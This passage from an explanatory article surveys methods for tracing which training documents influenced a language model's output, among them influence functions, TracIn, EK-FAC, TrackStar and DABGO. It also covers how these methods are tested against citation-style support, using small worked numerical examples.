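$$\nabla L(q,\theta^*)^{\top}\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}=-\nabla L(q,\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(s,\theta^*)$$

6. Multiplying this rate by $\epsilon=-1/n$ gives the estimated effect of deleting the document. With $\theta_{-s}$ for the weights after retraining without $s$,
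$$L(q,\theta_{-s})-L(q,\theta^*)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q,\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(s,\theta^*)$$

The left side is the leave-one-out effect on the log-probability of the output. A positive value means the output would have been less likely without the document, and such a document is called a proponent of the output. Most methods drop the factor $1/n$ because it is the same for every document and so doesn't affect the ranking.

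Without $H$, the right side would only measure whether the gradients of the document and the query point in the same direction. The Hessian accounts for how sharply the loss on the rest of the corpus rises as each weight moves. Suppose the average loss curves a hundred times as sharply along one weight as along another, and a document's gradient is equally large for both. Removing the document then moves the first weight only a hundredth as far as the second.

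The formula also takes less computation than retraining, which would need a new run for each document. A program can compute $H^{-1}\nabla L(q,\theta^*)$ once for a query and then multiply the result by each document's gradient.

### An example with three numbers

The estimate can be compared with actual retraining on a very small model. The model has one weight $\theta$, always predicts $\theta$, and is trained on the numbers 1, 2 and 6. The loss on a number $s$ is half the squared error, $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-s)^2$. The average loss is lowest at the mean of the training data, so $\theta^*=3$. If the query value is 5, the query loss is $\frac{1}{2}(3-5)^2=2$.

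Without the 6, the model would predict 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2. The query loss would be $\frac{1}{2}(1.5-5)^2=6.125$, an increase of 4.125. The gradient of the loss on a number $s$ is $\theta-s$, which is $-2$ for the query and $-3$ for the 6. The second derivative is 1, so $H=1$, and the formula gives an estimated increase of $\frac{1}{3}\times(-2)\times(-3)=2$.

| Number removed | New prediction | Actual change in query loss | Estimated change |
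|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 | +4.125 | +2 |
| 2 | 3.5 | −0.875 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 4 | −1.5 | −1.33 |

The estimates rank the numbers correctly and get every sign right. The 6 is a proponent, while the 1 and the 2 keep the prediction too low. But the estimate for the 6 is less than half the true effect, for two reasons. The formula moves the prediction by 1 instead of 1.5 because it still includes the deleted number's curvature. It also treats the query loss as a straight line, although the loss gets steeper as the prediction moves away from 5. With the correct movement of 1.5, a straight line would give an effect of 3, and the increasing steepness adds the remaining 1.125. For the 1, the two errors have opposite signs and partly cancel, so its estimate is closer.

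Both errors shrink as the corpus grows, since deleting one of a million numbers hardly changes the mean. The derivation also assumes that training reached a minimum and that $H$ has an inverse. Neither is generally true of large language models, which makes the meaning of the scores uncertain.

### Following the training run

TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced, doesn't need the Hessian at all. It asks how much the query loss fell or rose whenever the training program used a document. If step $t$ uses only the document $s$, the weights change from $\theta_t$ to

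$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\nabla L(s,\theta_t)$$

where the learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the size of the step. For a small step, the fall in the query loss is roughly

$$L(q,\theta_t)-L(q,\theta_{t+1})\approx\eta_t\,\nabla L(q,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(s,\theta_t)$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and the step lowered the query loss. The document's influence is the sum of the changes from all steps that used $s$. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the method as dividing the total change in the query loss, from random weights to the finished model, among the training examples.

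Suppose the three-number model starts at 0, uses each number once, and always moves halfway towards it. In the order 6, 2, 1, its prediction goes from 0 to 3, then to 2.5, then to 1.75. The query loss goes from 12.5 to 2, then to 3.125, then to 5.28, so the 6 gets credit for lowering the loss by 10.5, and the 2 and the 1 are each counted as raising it. In the order 1, 2, 6, the 1 instead gets credit for lowering the loss by 2.375, because it moves the prediction from 0 to 0.5, which is closer to 5.

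The 1 did help in that run, but not by that much. If the run had skipped it, the final query loss would have been only 0.18 higher, because the later steps would have made up most of the difference. TracIn records what happened at each step and doesn't estimate how the rest of training would have gone otherwise. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) more generally contrasts methods that define influence through changes to the training set with TracIn, which leaves the training set fixed and follows the model over time.

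The survey also points out that the exact division requires one document per step, which would make training far too slow. Real training programs use large batches, so each change in the loss belongs to many documents at once. Recording the query loss at every step is expensive too, and impossible if the query comes up only after training. In practice, TracIn therefore uses checkpoints, copies of the weights that developers save during training:

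$$\mathrm{TracIn}(s,q)=\sum_{t\in C}\eta_t\,\nabla L(q,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(s,\theta_t)$$

Here $C$ is the set of checkpoints. According to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024), this version assumes that training used every document once between consecutive checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that using only a few selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. Documents with unusually large gradients are another problem, because they get high scores for almost any query.

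If TracIn uses only the final checkpoint, its score equals the influence function without the Hessian $H$, up to a constant factor. Sindlinger and colleagues use this relationship to compare methods for large models, which differ mainly in what they substitute for $H$.

### Approximating the curvature

The Hessian of a model with 52 billion weights has about $2.7\times10^{21}$ entries, so nobody can store it, let alone invert it. It may also have no inverse, or curve downwards in some directions. Grosse and colleagues replace it with the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$, which treats the network's outputs as changing in a straight line with the weights and never curves downwards. They also add a small constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, known as damping, so that an inverse always exists. Their score is thus

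$$\nabla L(q,\theta)^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(s,\theta)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. $G$ is as large as the Hessian, so they approximate it with a method called EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature.

EK-FAC ignores the curvature between weights in different layers, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block still has 16 trillion entries. But for a single token, the gradient for each weight is the product of the signal at the weight's input and an error signal at its output. If these two signals vary independently, the whole block can be computed from two much smaller tables that a computer can easily invert. One holds the average product of every pair of inputs and has 1 million entries, and the other holds the average product of every pair of error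 signals and has 16 million.

The independence assumption is only roughly true, and EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction reduces the resulting error. The two tables determine 4 million directions for changing the layer's weights, and the assumption implies a curvature along each. EK-FAC keeps these directions but measures the curvatures from gradients. The program computes these gradients using tokens sampled from the model's predictions, because gradients from the actual training text would give a different and less suitable matrix.

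Earlier work mostly used LiSSA, an algorithm that approximates the inverse by repeated correction. It often needs thousands of rounds per query, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. EK-FAC needs to be fitted only once per model, and each query then takes little computation. Grosse and colleagues found the two about equally accurate at estimating the effect of small changes around the finished model. They applied EK-FAC only to the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the weights. They treated the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, as fixed, so the scores probably miss some influence.

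The score is a sum over layers and over the tokens of the training document, so researchers can also highlight which parts of a long passage matter. If a passage is influential because it trains the model to predict "George" after "President", the highlight falls on "President", where the model makes that prediction. A token's score may also reflect information from elsewhere in the passage, so it doesn't show what would happen if that token alone were missing.

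### Choosing which documents to score

Once the curvature is handled, most of the compute goes to calculating a gradient for every training document. Grosse and colleagues estimate that doing this for a whole corpus would take as much compute as pretraining, and a simple program would have to repeat it for every query. They tried two ways to avoid this.

In query batching, a program computes a document's gradient once, multiplies it with the gradients of many queries and then discards it. To fit hundreds of queries into memory, Grosse and colleagues compress each query's gradient. For the layer with 4 million weights, they would keep 32 pairs of vectors, or 160,000 numbers. They compared the scores with and without compression and report that the error was negligible.

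Sindlinger and colleagues found larger discrepancies when they compared batching with two versions of the method that compress the gradients of queries and documents by random projection. The rankings from the two projection versions had correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 with each other, but only 0.20 to 0.75 with the rankings from batching. The projection could be the cause rather than the batching, since both of the versions that agreed use it. The comparison was small, with 16 pairs of queries for each grammatical phenomenon, but it suggests that the top-ranked documents can depend heavily on how the program saves memory.

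The other way is to search before computing gradients. Grosse and colleagues used a variant of BM25 to select the 10,000 passages that best matched the words of the query, and calculated influence only for those. The causal method then relies on a search that ignores the model, and only the scores depend on the model.

A model might guess that Carleton College is in the USA because thousands of other colleges are. BM25 gives "Carleton" far more weight than "college", so pages about the college and about Carleton University in Ottawa would rank first, and many of the pages about other colleges that led to the guess might never be scored. The page with Carleton College's address could then get the highest score only because those pages were left out, and a developer could wrongly conclude that the model had learned the fact from it.

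Grosse and colleagues say that filtering candidates by shared words significantly biases their results and would hide some of the most interesting cases, where a model generalises between texts with few words in common. Filtering also complicates comparisons, because two queries may have different influential passages only because the word search returned different candidates. A filtered ranking also cannot show that influential documents tend to share words with the output, since the filter has already selected for shared words.

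Filtering doesn't change a candidate's score, so it doesn't make an irrelevant passage look influential. In the shutdown example, it led to a darkly comic text in which a chronically ill person's body parts and anxieties argue with each other. Grosse and colleagues connect this text to the refusal through the theme of struggling on. But the filter may exclude more influential passages, so it is unsafe to conclude that none exist elsewhere in the corpus. Scoring a random sample of the corpus avoids the bias towards shared words but misses most individual documents.

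### TrackStar

Chang and colleagues designed TrackStar to score every passage in the corpus without filtering. It turns each text $x$, whether a training document or a query, into a vector $g(x)$, and compares the vectors of a document and a query:

$$g(x)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(x,\theta)}{\sqrt{V}},\qquad \mathrm{score}(s,q)=\frac{g(s)\cdot g(q)}{\lVert g(s)\rVert\,\lVert g(q)\rVert}$$

TrackStar computes a training document's gradient over all of its tokens, and a query's gradient over only the model's answer, not the prompt. Both gradients include all weights except those that first turn tokens into vectors. TrackStar then changes each gradient in four steps.

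The division by $\sqrt{V}$ is the optimiser correction. The optimiser is the part of the training program that converts gradients into changes to the weights, and $V$ is its running estimate of the average squared gradient for each weight. Some weights have large gradients whatever the text is. If one weight's gradients are typically around 100 and another's around 1, the division turns gradients of 100 and 3 into 1 and 3, so the unusual gradient, 3, stands out. The optimiser made a similar adjustment during training, so the corrected gradients are also closer to the weight changes the documents caused. In terms of the influence function, the correction accounts for the curvature along each weight but not between weights.

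The matrix $P$ is the random projection, which compresses the 8 billion numbers in a gradient to 65,536 by adding them up in random combinations. If two gradients had a large product before the projection, they will probably still have one afterwards. A program can therefore store one short vector per document and use it for all later queries, whereas query batching has to recompute every document's gradient whenever new queries arrive. The optimiser correction has to come before the projection because it adjusts the number for each weight separately, and the projection mixes those numbers together.

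The matrix $R$ brings in more of the curvature. It records how the components of the compressed gradients vary together across many texts, and multiplying by $R^{-1/2}$ shrinks the directions in which nearly all gradients are large. At first, Chang and colleagues found that many top-ranked passages merely resembled the form of the question. Every question about a country ended in "is located in the following country:", so part of every query's gradient reflected this wording. They therefore mixed two versions of the matrix:

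$$R=\lambda R_{\text{eval}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{train}}$$

The matrix mixes $R_{\text{train}}$, computed from training documents, with $R_{\text{eval}}$, computed from the test questions, which share their wording. The mixing proportion $\lambda$, which is unrelated to damping, is 0.90 or 0.99 depending on the documents. It is chosen so that the mixture downweights roughly the 1,000 strongest directions that the questions have in common. Using $R_{\text{eval}}$ alone would exaggerate directions that are rare among the questions, and with few questions the matrix may have no inverse.

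As a result, a document's score for one answer depends on which other questions the researchers ask. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing what to play down is somewhat subjective. For outputs that don't come from a set of similar questions, they suggest using $R_{\text{train}}$ alone, which performs slightly worse.

Finally, dividing the product by the lengths of the two vectors makes the score depend only on the angle between them. Without this unit normalisation, long and repetitive passages rank highly for unrelated queries because their gradients are large. For example, a query with the vector $(1,0)$ has a product of 10 with a document at $(10,100)$ and of 3 with one at $(3,1)$, although the second document points in nearly the same direction as the query. After normalisation, the scores are about 0.10 and 0.95. In Chang and colleagues' tests, this step improved the rankings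 most. The optimiser correction and $R_{\text{train}}$ each helped by a similar amount, but using both helped little more than using one, presumably because both approximate the same curvature.

The normalised score no longer estimates how much the query loss would change. In the three-number example, every gradient would become 1 or −1, so the 1 and the 2 would tie, although removing the 1 makes more difference. The score instead favours documents whose effect on the query is large relative to their effect on everything else. Normalisation can also introduce a new bias, towards very short texts. When Sindlinger and colleagues used the same normalisation, they often found fragments without a verb near the top, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to the extra weight that normalisation gives to a single mention in a short sequence.

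### Training on the output

All of these methods need a gradient for every document they score. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by reversing the question and estimating how the training documents would be affected if the model learned the output.

The DABGO method makes two copies of the model. It trains one for ten steps to lower the loss on the output, and the other for ten steps to raise it. Each step makes smaller changes to weights that matter more for the training data as a whole, so that the copies don't lose too much of what the model learned. DABGO then computes each training document's loss under both copies and scores the document by the absolute difference between the two losses.

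This relies on a hypothesis from earlier work that influence is mirrored, meaning that a document affects an output about as much as the output would affect the document. The influence function gives some support for this, because the Hessian is symmetric and so swapping $s$ and $q$ in the formula leaves the result unchanged. Influence may not be mirrored for larger changes to a real network.

In the three-number model, training on the query value 5 might move the prediction from 3 to 3.1, and training against it might move the prediction to 2.9. The loss on the 6 is 4.205 in the first case and 4.805 in the second, so the 6 scores 0.6. The 1 scores 0.4 and the 2 scores 0.2. These scores are in the same proportions as the influence estimates of 2, −1.33 and −0.67, but they lack the signs. The 1 therefore ranks second, although it does more than any other number to keep the prediction away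 from 5. A document with a high score is connected to the output, but it may have made the output less likely.

Earlier methods trained the model only against the output. One of them, from *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, scored whole datasets rather than single documents. Berdoz and colleagues found that training against the output works fairly well alone, but that training both toward and against it works better. They tested DABGO on two small models, one trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and the other on 2 million tokens of literature.

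Their main test takes one training step on the top-ranked passages and counts any change in the output's probability, whether up or down, so it can't detect the problem with signs either. They also ran a retraining check that can. For four sentences from the literary model, they removed the 20, 50 or 100 top-ranked passages and trained again from scratch. The loss on the sentences rose more with DABGO's choices than with those of BM25, an embedding search or TrackStar without its question-specific mixing. DABGO's lists must therefore have contained enough proponents to outweigh any documents that worked against the output. But the check used very few sentences and a tiny corpus of 2 million tokens. DABGO also has to run every document through both copies of the model again for each new output, which would take a lot of computation with a large corpus.

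### Similarity inside the model

Comparing hidden states, the vectors a model computes between its input and its output probabilities, takes less computation. Texts that the model processes in similar ways have similar hidden states, so the training documents whose hidden states are closest to those of an output seem like natural candidates for its causes.

Steerling-8B, the model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, comes with a search of this kind. The search splits an output into chunks and averages the model's hidden states over the tokens in each chunk. The vectors for the training documents come from a different model, so a small network converts each chunk's vector to that model's format before the search finds the nearest matches. Steerling-8B therefore affects the vectors for the output but not those for the documents.

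The Steerling team makes no causal claim about the results because inverting the Hessian is intractable at their scale. Approximations such as EK-FAC exist for much larger models, but Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to search only part of a corpus, and Steerling-8B trained on more than a trillion tokens.

Similar hidden states show that the trained model processes two texts similarly, but not why. Both Carleton models might represent their sentence about the college much as they represent the address page, although only one of them learned the fact from that page. Gradient methods can also be wrong about this, but they estimate an effect that retraining could check. For a document the model has never seen, an influence score predicts the effect of adding it to the training data, which a similarity score does not.

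## How each approach is tested

Testing whether a document influenced a model takes further training, whereas testing whether it supports a statement only requires someone to read both and apply a rule for what counts as support.

### The "According to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a rule called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement $s$ passes for a set of passages $P$ if an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s". In their example, a user asks a chatbot how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and it replies that he was 25. A Wikipedia paragraph doesn't state his age, but it gives his birth date (25 February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968), so a listener who does the subtraction will accept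 the reply as supported.

A judge can't check "he was 25 years old" without knowing who was 25 and when, so the judge has to test the full statement that the words express in the conversation, including Harrison's name and the album. The name alone isn't enough, because Harrison was 25 for only one year. Rashkin and colleagues have annotators first decide whether they can understand the statement, and only then whether the passages support it. Annotators using this procedure reached moderate to high agreement.

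Some cases remain hard to judge. Suppose a source gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and a model writes that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the judge has to know that these films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the cinema versions.

Like an entailment check, the test doesn't establish whether the source is right. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of sources to other measures.

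People can't read every passage that a large experiment retrieves, so Chang and colleagues used an entailment model with 11 billion weights to judge whether each one supports a fact. The model scores three sentences at a time, and a passage counts as supporting the fact if any of these scores is at least 0.5. The researchers checked samples of accepted and rejected passages by hand, without seeing how the model had classified them, and found 13 percent false positives and 11 percent false negatives. In just over half of the errors, the passage implied the fact but arguably didn't entail it.

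These rates matter because a single wrongly accepted passage can make a failed search count as a success. They also don't show whether the judge makes more mistakes with one method's passages than another's. A word search returns passages that contain the right names, and these may be the easiest to mistake for support.

### Scoring citations and rankings

The coverage of an answer with citations is the share of its statements that at least one cited document supports. Its citation precision is the share of its citations that support the statement they accompany. Suppose an answer has four statements and five citations. Three of the citations support their statements, but two of those three support the same statement. The answer's coverage is 2/4 and its citation precision is 3/5. Researchers need both numbers because a system can raise its coverage by citing twenty documents for every statement,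 or its precision by citing only the document most likely to support its statement. Neither number measures whether the model used the cited documents.

For a ranked list, the usual measure is the mean reciprocal rank:

$$\mathrm{MRR}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_q}$$

Here $Q$ is the set of questions and $\text{rank}_q$ is the position of the first correct document for question $q$. A question contributes zero if the search finds no correct document. For example, if the first correct document is at rank 1 for one question and rank 4 for another, and the search finds none for a third, the score is $(1+0.25+0)/3\approx0.417$.

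Chang and colleagues use recall at 10 to mean the share of questions with a correct document among the top ten. In the same example it is 2/3, because ranks 1 and 4 count equally. Other researchers use the name for the share of all correct documents that reach the top ten. In one test in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022), nearly all of a method's top ten were correct, but its recall at 10 in this sense was only 8 percent because each question had far more than ten correct documents.

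The mean reciprocal rank depends only on the rank of the first correct document for each query. That suits a reader who needs one page to check a sentence, but not a developer who wants to delete every page from which the model learned a mistake.

Scores also depend on how many wrong documents are in the collection. Akyürek and colleagues could not feasibly score all their training examples, so for each question they ranked only the correct documents plus BM25's top 100 and 200 random ones. This makes the task easier for the causal methods but doesn't change BM25's score, so any method that loses to BM25 on the short list would also lose in a full search. When Chang and colleagues tested TRAK, an earlier gradient method, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401 with about 300 wrong candidates per question and 0.001 with 19.6 million sentences.

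### Removing documents and retraining

The most direct way to test a method that identifies causes is to use it to predict the effect of removing a document, then retrain the model without that document and compare the results. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) lists the correlation between predicted and actual leave-one-out effects among the field's mainstream tests. This test requires at least one training run for each document tested.

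Removing many documents at once gives a larger effect. The brittleness test measures how many of the top-ranked documents must be removed before the model changes its answer. If 20 are enough with one method and another takes 100, the first method has found more important documents. Other researchers remove a fixed number and measure how much worse the model gets, which requires a control because a model may get worse just from having less training data. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) therefore also retrains the small language model GPT-2 after removing randomly chosen passages. Even with a control, the test shows only that the removed documents mattered as a group, and some of them may have had no effect.

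The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, tests a method's scores for the whole corpus and not only for the top of the list. Researchers draw random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$ of the training data, often half of it each, and train new models on every subset. The method being tested predicts the result for a subset by adding up the scores of the documents in it. For a query $q$, the LDS is

$$\mathrm{LDS}(q)=\rho\left(\Big\{\sum_{s\in S_j}\tau_q(s)\Big\}_{j=1}^{M},\ \{F_q(S_j)\}_{j=1}^{M}\right)$$

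where $\tau_q(s)$ is the score of document $s$, $F_q(S_j)$ is the output's average log-probability in models trained on $S_j$, and $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the two lists. Researchers then average the result over many queries.

The three-number model illustrates what a high score means. For a query value of 5, the influence formula gave a score of 2 to the number 6, −0.67 to the number 2 and −1.33 to the number 1.

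| Training subset | Sum of scores | Query loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 6 | 1.33 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 6 | 0.67 | 1.125 |
| 1 and 2 | −2 | 6.125 |

A higher sum should go with a lower loss, and it does in every row, so the LDS is a perfect 1. But the formula estimated less than half of the true effect of removing the 6, so a method can have a perfect LDS even when its estimates of effect size are badly wrong.

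The LDS is expensive. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) used 100 random subsets for its language model and trained a model from scratch on each. Many researchers average five runs per subset to reduce the effect of chance, which would make 500 runs. Too few runs make a method look worse than it is. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the size of this effect for the ordinary correlation:

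$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

Here $R$ is the number of runs per subset, and $\lambda$ is the variance from chance in training divided by the variance from the choice of subset. The estimated $\lambda$ was 0.39 for GPT-2 and 3.43 for an image classifier. With five runs per subset, a method whose true correlation is 0.5 would appear to have a correlation of 0.48 on GPT-2 and 0.39 on the image classifier.

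Vary and colleagues estimate the effect of chance from two runs per subset and correct for it. This reproduced the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer runs, though only on small models. Researchers can also reuse results, as *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs* did when it took its subsets and losses from an earlier project and so needed no new training runs for this score. But *DATE-LM*, the benchmark of attribution methods on practical tasks, says that scaling such tests up much further is infeasible.

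The LDS also doesn't measure how documents work together. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) points out that it assumes the effects of documents add up. Suppose five pages give Carleton College's address, and the model learns the address if at least one of them remains in the training data. Adding up five individual scores can't represent this. The test would barely detect the failure, because a random half of the corpus lacks all five pages only about once in 32 draws. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes more generally that different joint effects can produce identical individual scores, so a test of those scores can't distinguish them.

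### One more training step

Instead of retraining, Chang and colleagues measure what happens if the finished model trains a little more. They take one training step on a single retrieved document and record how much the probability of the answer changes. They then return to the finished model for the next document. The tail-patch score is the average change over the top ten documents for every question:

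$$\text{tail-patch}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{1}{10}\sum_{s\in\text{top}_{10}(q)}\big[p(y_q\mid x_q;\theta_{+s})-p(y_q\mid x_q;\theta)\big]$$

where $\theta_{+s}$ are the weights after the extra step on document $s$. If a step on one page raises the probability of "USA" from 0.30 to 0.31 and the other nine steps change nothing, the score for that question is 0.1 percentage points. With 5,415 questions, testing a method takes 54,150 separate steps, which is very little next to pretraining the model again.

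But the score measures the effect of seeing a document once more at the end of training, not the effect of never having seen it. Suppose the first Carleton model learned the address from the address page so well that it now predicts it almost perfectly. Another training step on that page will hardly change the prediction, so the page gets a score near zero even though it caused the sentence. A page from outside the training corpus could get a high score, although it can't have caused the sentence.

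### Planting facts

Akyürek and colleagues avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance what the model will learn. They look for facts that a pretrained model doesn't know, then fine-tune it (train it further) on sentences that state those facts. If the model then gives the right answers, they know which sentences taught it. They count a fact as new if the right answer was not among the model's top three guesses before fine-tuning but was its first guess afterwards.

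This rule can fail. The model may have partly learned the fact before fine-tuning, which then only made the model more likely to state it. The model may also have inferred the fact from another sentence. For example, it can learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that says he was born in Honolulu, and the labels would mostly miss such sentences. Akyürek and colleagues therefore built a further test with 5,000 invented entities and random relations between them. An entity might appear as "entity-4" in one place and "IV-entity" in another, which makes word matching less useful.

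*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses invented facts, but changes one property of the training set at a time. In one task, the model learns new functions, each of which always returns the same value. The researchers vary the number of documents that teach each function from 1 to 50, and can add distractors, which have the same form as the test question but describe other functions. If a method fails, they can see whether repetition or misleading wording made it worse. Static benchmarks differ in many ways at once. Yu and colleagues give this as one reason BM25 beats influence methods on some of them and loses on others.

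Testing with planted facts requires only fine-tuning, which takes much less compute than pretraining, though Yu and colleagues still used about 2,400 GPU-hours for their main comparison of methods. They acknowledge that they test only single-token answers and that the invented function names make the task easier for BM25.

The labels identify the documents that *could* have taught the model a fact. If 50 documents state it, all 50 count as correct, even if the model learned it from the first few and gained nothing from the rest. Documents that don't state the fact count as wrong, even if they influenced the answer in another way, as a distractor might by helping the model learn to complete sentences of that form. Tests with invented facts also can't measure how often a model guesses from names, because they are designed to make guessing impossible.

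### What DATE-LM measures

*DATE-LM* mostly tests whether attribution methods are useful for particular jobs, and it has three kinds of task.

In training data selection, a method chooses documents, a model trains on them, and researchers measure how well the model answers standard test questions. To save money, the pretraining version of this test adds only 200 training steps to an existing model. At the later of two stages, average accuracy ranged from 49.8 percent with random documents to 50.6 percent with a classifier that picks educational text. The test is better suited to finding which data are good for a model in general than to explaining why it wrote a certain sentence.

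The filtering task mixes fewer than 100 unsafe conversations with 10,000 harmless ones and measures how high a method ranks the unsafe ones, with 1 as a perfect score. A classifier that uses only the text averaged 0.83, while the best gradient method averaged 0.70. This isn't surprising, because the labels depend on the content of the texts and not on their effect on the model. A harder version adds conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. Methods lose points for ranking these highly, even though such refusals may well have affected the model's behaviour.

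The factual task in *DATE-LM* comes closest to testing causes. It takes questions about real facts and consistently replaces some of the answers, for instance "Italy" with "Canada". One altered example says that caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, was created in Canada. After fine-tuning, a model wrote that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada. A method has to find the altered examples, and its score depends on its mean reciprocal rank and on the share of those examples among its top 50. The cheese example doesn't support the claim about Ferrero, so a method gets credit here for finding a cause that isn't a supporting source. *DATE-LM* also removes each method's top ten examples per swap, retrains the model, and checks how often it still gives the altered answer.

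### Do the tests favour one side?

Many comparisons count a causal method as right only if its top documents state the fact. This assumes that the documents that caused the model's answer also support it. For the second Carleton model, which guessed from the college's name, an accurate causal method would rank pages about other colleges above the address page and get a reciprocal rank near zero. BM25 would rank the address page first and get a reciprocal rank of 1.

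Chang and colleagues' test adds to this problem because their main comparison always used the answer in the key, even when the model had answered differently. In those cases, a causal method had to find the source of an answer the model didn't give. Chang and colleagues and Akyürek and colleagues also acknowledge that shared wording helps BM25. When the *DATE-LM* team used an older set of questions, BM25 found many more of the labelled sentences than LESS, a gradient method, but removing LESS's choices made the model forget more facts than removing BM25's.

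Akyürek and colleagues reasonably reply that people expect attribution methods to trace facts, and that their own aim was to test this one function. The objection is also much weaker for planted facts, which the model could hardly have learned without the documents that state them. It is strongest for facts from pretraining, which the model may have guessed.

The tail-patch score may be biased the other way. For a small step of size $\eta$ on document $s$, with the optimiser correction $V$ from the previous section, the log-probability of the answer rises by about

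$$\eta\,\nabla L(q,\theta)\cdot\frac{\nabla L(s,\theta)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

This is almost exactly what a simple gradient method calculates. A gradient method could therefore do well by predicting the effect of one step on the finished model, without being any better at finding the documents that mattered during training.

However, using gradients doesn't guarantee a better tail-patch score than BM25's. When Chang and colleagues searched the whole pretraining corpus, a version of their method that ranks documents by nearly this product scored far lower than BM25. Unit normalisation moves the ranking away from this product, yet it greatly raised the score, which they put down to less noise.

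The main defence of the tail-patch score is that leave-one-out retraining, the LDS and similar tests take too much compute for a model of this size, so the alternative may be no test of influence at all. That is a good reason to use the score, but the bias remains, and the score still measures the effect of further training rather than what happened in the original run. If a method beats BM25 on this score, training the finished model again on the documents it retrieves has more effect than doing the same with BM25's documents.

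### Tests that could be fair to both

Removing documents and retraining the model is probably the fairest way to compare how well methods find the causes of an output. Each method is used to select the same number of documents from the same corpus, and the model is retrained without them. The best method is the one whose selection, when removed, most reduces the probability of the output. This result doesn't depend on whether the documents state the fact or on any method's gradients. A text search could easily do better than an influence method on this test. If the model learned Carleton's address from five similar pages, BM25 might find all five, while an influence method might find only two, and the retrained model could still learn the address from the other three.

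The comparison needs a random control and several training runs. It also needs lists of different lengths, because one method may be better at finding the single most important document and another at finding every copy. Yu and colleagues come close to this. They remove lists of increasing length on an existing set of facts, average the results of eight retraining runs, and score BM25 alongside the gradient methods. But such a test is practical only for small models or for fine-tuning, and methods that do well there may not do well on pretraining.

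Tests with planted facts can also be fair if the documents' wording varies. BM25 has an advantage when documents share rare words with the question, and it can hardly find them when they share none. Supporting pages on the web range between these extremes, so a fair test would report results at several levels of word overlap.

A fair test of support would have people apply the "According to" rule to every method's documents without knowing which method found them. Influence methods may do badly on this test, but that would show only that they are poor at finding citations.

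## Whether supporting and influential documents are the same

Published comparisons on facts mostly agree that search is better at finding documents that state a fact, while the best influence method finds passages that change the model's answer more. This doesn't settle whether supporting and influential documents are different, because a poor influence method would also miss documents that state the fact.

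### Real facts and invented facts

In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues introduced the first quantitative benchmark for fact tracing, the task of finding the training examples that taught a model a particular fact. The benchmark has two datasets.

FTRACE-TREX uses real facts from sentences in Wikipedia abstracts. For each fact in a sentence, the researchers hid either the subject or the object and trained the model to fill the gap. A sentence about Barack Obama's birthplace could become one example with "Obama" missing and another with "Hawaii" missing. This produced about 1.56 million training examples. The test questions express the same facts in fixed templates. Each question has 83 correct training examples on average, counting different gaps in the same sentence separately.

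The researchers fine-tuned mT5-base, a multilingual language model that had already trained on all of Wikipedia. They tested attribution methods on facts the model seemed to have learned in fine-tuning. On a scale of 100, BM25 had a mean reciprocal rank of 77.6. TracIn, which adds up gradient products over checkpoints, reached 62.4 at best, and a comparison of hidden states reached 64.3. Adding the scores of these two methods gave the best model-dependent result, 67.7. The methods ranked only a short list of candidates, so BM25's lead would be at least as large in a full search.

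The model-dependent methods may have traced little of the model's learning here. TracIn did far better with checkpoints from pretraining (62.4) than from fine-tuning (48.6), although the model had supposedly learned these facts during fine-tuning. Hidden states worked best from the model's first layer, which does little more than look up a vector for each token. Akyürek and colleagues infer that comparing hidden states works largely by matching words, which BM25 already does very well.

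FTRACE-SYNTH, a further test, connects invented entities through 37 real relations, such as "was written in", and varies both the spelling of the entities and the wording of the relations. The model answered none of the questions correctly before fine-tuning and 81 percent afterwards. TracIn scored a perfect 100, hidden states 99.6 and BM25 87.7.

The difference is larger across the top ten examples, where 99.5 percent of TracIn's were correct, against 52 percent of BM25's. BM25 presumably found a first correct example so often because some correct examples spelled the entity as the question did, and one such example is enough for a high reciprocal rank.

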